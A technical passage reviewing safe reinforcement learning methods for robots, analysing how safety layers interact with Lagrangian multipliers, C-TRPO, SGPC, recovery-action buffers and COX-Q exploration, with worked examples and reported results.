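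With a cost limit of 25 and a learning rate of 0.05, each update adds $0.05\,(J_C-25)$ to the multiplier $\lambda$. If the unprotected policy has a cost of 60, $\lambda$ rises by 1.75. If a safety layer prevents two-thirds of the contacts, the measured cost is 20 and $\lambda$ falls by 0.25, although the policy proposes the same actions. If $\lambda$ started at 2, it reaches zero after eight such updates, and the training objective then no longer discourages the policy from proposing collisions.

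As the policy's proposals get worse, more of them get past the layer and the measured cost rises again. The multiplier can settle only when the measured cost is at the limit of 25, so after training, the robot with the layer has the same cost as a robot trained by the Lagrangian method alone. If the layer still prevents two-thirds of the contacts, the policy's proposals would cost 75 per episode without it, which is three times the limit.

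A better layer might keep the cost below 25 whatever actions the policy proposes. Then $\lambda$ would stay at zero, and the combination would be ordinary reinforcement learning with a safety layer. That is safe as long as the layer can correct the proposed actions enough to stay under the limit, which the unrolling layer without its penalty could not do for a robot that had learned to run as fast as possible.

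A more responsive multiplier doesn't help, because it responds to the same misleading cost. This applies to the multiplier Stooke and colleagues use and to the disturbance-cancelling one Zhang and colleagues use.

Off-policy Lagrangian methods may be less exposed. *SafeRL-Kit* updates the multiplier from the critic's estimates:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\Big[\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big(Q_C(s,\pi(s))-\epsilon\big)\Big]^+,$$

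where $D$ is the replay buffer, $\epsilon$ is the limit and $\pi(s)$ is the proposed action. If the critic learned from executed actions, and its targets use the policy's next action without correction, then $Q_C(s,\pi(s))$ estimates what would happen with the layer off. The multiplier keeps rising while the proposals are dangerous. The price is that the critic has to judge actions that the layer no longer lets the robot take, so it has less and less data where its estimate matters most. If the critic learned from proposals and their corrected outcomes instead, the layer lowers the multiplier just as it does on-policy.

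Trust-region methods have no multiplier of this kind, but they too depend on the measured cost. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) introduces C-TRPO, which changes the distance measure in TRPO so that a policy near the cost limit can move only a little further towards it. A rise of 0.5 in predicted cost adds about six times as much to the cost-related part of the distance when the policy is 1 below the limit as when it is 5 below. A safety layer that widens this measured margin therefore allows larger policy updates.

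C-TRPO also has a recovery mode. Once the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm updates the policy only to reduce cost, until the cost is below 80% of the limit, or 20 for a limit of 25. If a safety layer held the measured cost at 20, recovery would end immediately, even if the policy's proposed actions would still have a cost of 60 without the layer.

On the other hand, a working layer might help C-TRPO start from a policy within the limit. In its ideal form, the method never violates the limit if it starts from such a policy, but an untrained policy may exceed the limit without a layer. Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight tasks and found that it had much less total excess cost during training than the other methods with high reward. They did not test it with a layer.

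### Keeping up the pressure on the policy

The effect on the multiplier follows from the update rule, but how much it matters in practice is still unknown. Several remedies exist, and experiments have tested some of their parts.

One option is to count interventions as costs. If the layer blocks 40 contacts and 20 still happen, the algorithm uses a cost of 60 and $\lambda$ rises by 1.75, as it would without the layer. However, this also counts false alarms, so 60 unnecessary interventions would bring the total to 120. $\lambda$ would then rise by 4.75, and the policy would learn to avoid safe places. A penalty on the size of each correction is gentler, because slightly unsafe proposals receive small penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested such a penalty in drone experiments, but without a multiplier.

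In a simulator, the designer can measure the real figure by running a few episodes with the layer off, then update $\lambda$ from those episodes. On a real robot, turning the layer off would bring back the collisions it is meant to prevent.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, deal with a similar weakness of Lagrangian methods. Even without a layer, $\lambda$ falls once the policy is within the limit, reward takes over, and the policy may drift out again. They add a second multiplier that doesn't fall. For each stored state, their method tries small random changes $\Delta a$ to the actor's action and picks the one that minimises

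$$\lambda_{\text{sgp}}\,\|\Delta a\|_1+\big[Q_C(s,a+\Delta a)-\hat g-d\big]^+,$$

where $\lambda_{\text{sgp}}$ is a fixed weight and $\hat g$ corrects the critic's average error. No change at all is always one of the candidates. The actor's loss then pulls the action towards the chosen one with a weight $\mu$. This weight grows whenever the method finds a useful change and otherwise keeps its value. If the policy leaves the limit again, the pull returns at full strength, whereas $\lambda$ would have to build up first.

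The tests covered eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. Adding the method to a Lagrangian version of SAC lowered the final policy's average cost on all eight tasks and raised reward on five. On one navigation task, cost fell from 21.3 to 12.6 and reward rose from 20.6 to 25.6. With TD3, cost fell on seven of the eight tasks. Average costs were often far below the limit, as one would expect from a weight that can't fall.

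Liu and colleagues use the corrected action only to train the actor, and the robot executes the original one, so their method does not directly protect the robot. The reported costs come from test episodes. The evidence supports using a multiplier with a memory, but does not yet support combining it with a layer that changes executed actions.

In that combination, the method would have to calibrate the critic against episodes without the layer, or not calibrate it at all. The method computes $\hat g$ by subtracting the measured cost from the critic's average estimate. Suppose the critic correctly estimates that the proposed actions would cost 60, but the layer holds the measured cost at 20. Ignoring the discount, $\hat g$ is then 40, so the method treats the estimate of 60 as 20 and the guidance switches off.

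If a reliable check exists, a designer can also drop the multiplier. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared a hard override with a Lagrangian penalty based on the same one-step prediction. The override had no violations by construction. On a simulated quadrotor, the best Lagrangian agent broke the constraint on up to 35% of steps, and the final one on 59%. On a pendulum, the final Lagrangian agents broke it on an average of 43% of steps, with a spread of 49 points, so some seeds satisfied the constraint and others almost never did. The comparison provides little evidence about using both methods together.

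### Stored recovery actions instead of a critic

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) combines a corrective layer with a Lagrangian method. The layer has no cost critic. It intervenes only when the robot is measurably in danger, by repeating an action that worked in a similar situation.

The method needs a graded cost that is 0 in a safe state, 1 for a failure, and between 0 and 1 when failure is close. This cost can come from a distance sensor or from the tilt of an object that might fall over. A state counts as dangerous when its cost is at least 0.5. Whenever an action takes the robot from a dangerous state to a safe one, the algorithm stores that action in a safety buffer, together with its reward and a few relevant features of the state. This buffer persists between updates, unlike PPO's ordinary data.

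After every episode, the algorithm uses k-means clustering to sort the $N$ stored recoveries into about $\sqrt N$ groups of similar recoveries. When the robot is next in danger, the layer finds the group that matches the current state. If that group contains the proposed action, the layer allows it. Otherwise, the layer substitutes the action with the highest recorded reward. For continuous actions, the method first divides the action space into a grid so that nearly equal actions count as the same.

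The clustering mainly speeds up the search. On the goal task, comparing the current state with every stored recovery gave almost the same reward as using $\sqrt N$ groups (both within 0.1 of 28.5). With only $N^{1/10}$ groups, very different situations ended up in the same group, and the reward fell to 20.7.

Hsu and colleagues tested the buffer on three navigation tasks with discrete actions and three manipulation tasks with continuous ones, using three random seeds. The table gives total failures during training, relative to the worst method on each task. Intrinsic Fear is an earlier method that learns to recognise states shortly before a failure. (The original table labels the column for PPO with the buffer as a Lagrangian method, evidently by mistake.)

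| Task | PPO | PPO with buffer | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian with buffer | CPO | Intrinsic Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Navigation | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Push Navigation | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Survival Navigation | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Fetch Push | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Pen Manipulation | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
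| Egg Manipulation | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Adding the buffer to PPO-Lagrangian cut failures from 0.70 to 0.29 on Goal Navigation and by a factor of seven on Fetch Push, where a robot arm must push a block without toppling it. The learning curves also show lower failure rates early in training, when Lagrangian methods do worst. Any effect the layer had on the multiplier therefore did not cancel the benefit on these tasks.

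On Pen Manipulation, where a robot hand turns a pen without dropping it, both versions scored 0.41, so the buffer brought no gain. The buffer does work on this task with plain PPO, where it more than halved the failures. Perhaps the buffer and the penalty mostly prevent the same drops. A weaker multiplier could also explain the result, but Hsu and colleagues don't report the multiplier's values, so we can't tell the two explanations apart.

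In Survival Navigation, which has moving obstacles, PPO with the buffer scored 0.05, and adding the Lagrangian penalty raised this to 0.12. With three seeds, chance is a likely explanation for the difference. The result looks like interference, but a falling multiplier can't be the cause because plain PPO has no multiplier.

The relative figures also don't show how often the robots still failed. In tests, the failure rate of PPO with the buffer ranged from 0.10 on Fetch Push to 0.45 on Goal Navigation. Intrinsic Fear failed less often than any version of the buffer on the first two tasks, but it earned the lowest reward on Goal Navigation because it treats every state shortly before a failure as if failure were certain.

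The trigger is well suited to early training because it relies on a measurement and is therefore as accurate on the first step as on the last. The response is poorly suited to this stage because the buffer is empty until the robot has escaped danger by luck. Hsu and colleagues first train the policy briefly without the layer, and any failures in that phase are part of the warm-up. The buffer also stores only successes, so an action that saved the robot once and failed nine times looks as good as one that worked every time.

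The safety layer may also intervene too late, since a fast robot may no longer be able to stop by the time its sensor reports a cost of 0.5. A larger danger zone lowered the failure rate on most tasks, but it can make the agent too cautious. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that a single recovery action may not be enough in complex situations, and propose storing short sequences of actions.

The published pseudocode overwrites the proposed action with the recovery action and doesn't specify which of the two enters PPO's on-policy update. If it is the recovery action, the probability ratios are wrong on every corrected step.

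### Limiting exploration by estimated cost

Off-policy algorithms can apply caution earlier, when they choose how to explore. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, by Li and colleagues, introduces COX-Q, which gathers data with a policy slightly different from the one it is training. COX-Q shifts the average action in a promising direction and uses its cost estimate to limit the size of the shift.

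The direction of the shift depends on whether the estimated cost is within the limit $d$. If the cost is within the limit, the shift follows the slope of an optimistic estimate of reward. If it isn't, the method combines the slopes for reward and cost, then adjusts the result so that the shift doesn't raise the estimated cost or lower the estimated reward. Without this adjustment, a strong reward slope could take the robot further into danger.

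For the size, let $\eta$ be the largest permitted step, $s$ the rate at which the estimated cost rises along the chosen direction, and $r=d-Q_C$ the room that is left. When the cost is rising and there is room, the step is

$$\eta^*=\min\Big(\eta,\;\frac{r}{s}\Big).$$

If there is no room and the cost would rise, the step is zero. Suppose the limit is 10, the estimate is 9.4 and a full step would add 1.5. The robot takes 40% of the step, because $0.6/1.5=0.4$. The method also shrinks $\eta$ when recently measured costs exceed the limit. (The printed formula for this has the opposite sign, but the accompanying description fits this reading.)

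COX-Q drops the lowest quantiles of its cost critics only where costs are frequent. On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, dropping quantiles can hinder learning, so Li and colleagues keep them all and train the policy on an average of the worst outcomes.

On four simulated robots with a speed limit, COX-Q needed less data to learn than the on-policy methods and kept its training cost near or below the cost limit, most clearly in the middle and late phases of training. Competing off-policy methods exceeded the cost limit on at least one robot. On five navigation tasks, COX-Q earned rewards similar to or higher than those of the other off-policy methods, and its training and test costs both ended below the limit. Each result comes from ten random seeds.

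Early in training on the navigation tasks, however, the critics underestimated the cost and the agent broke the limit. Replacing the exploration rule with simpler ones made little difference there. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, the main bottleneck is underestimation rather than how the agent explores.

This follows from the formula for the step. If the true cost is 30 but a new critic estimates 0.2, and a full step appears to add 0.1, there seems to be room for 98 full steps, so the robot takes the full step every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes accurate estimates.

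In three driving scenarios, COX-Q had fewer collisions in tests but more unsafe events in training than the off-policy method of Wu and colleagues, which doesn't explore optimistically. At a junction without traffic lights, with one training run per method, COX-Q had 12 collisions in 2,000 test drives, compared with 23 for the other method. While gathering data, it had 1,123 collisions and departures from the road, compared with 739. The training counts leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the critics were least trained.

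A safety layer could cover this period if its check doesn't depend on the same critics. A layer that checks actions with the same $Q_C$ would rely on the same estimate of 0.2 and approve the same actions. A check based on a measured distance, known physics or a backup policy from a simulator would fail in different circumstances from the critics. The layer would receive the action after the exploratory shift, and an off-policy algorithm could easily store the executed action.

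The layer would have two side effects that need attention. COX-Q adjusts its largest step to the measured cost, so a layer that lowers this cost would allow larger exploration steps, much as it lowers a multiplier. The layer would also make costs rarer, and rare costs are already the method's main problem. If an episode has 20 contacts instead of 60, collecting 100 contacts to train the critic takes five episodes instead of fewer than two. The algorithm could partly make up for this by recording interventions as near misses, with a cost taken from the layer's prediction.

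Li and colleagues did not test COX-Q with a safety layer. For early training, they suggest using reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can stay safe, or a learned model of the environment. A fair experiment would run COX-Q with and without an independent safety layer and count every violation from the first step. It would also record the actions the policy proposed before the layer corrected them, because the layer can keep the cost low even when the policy is unsafe.
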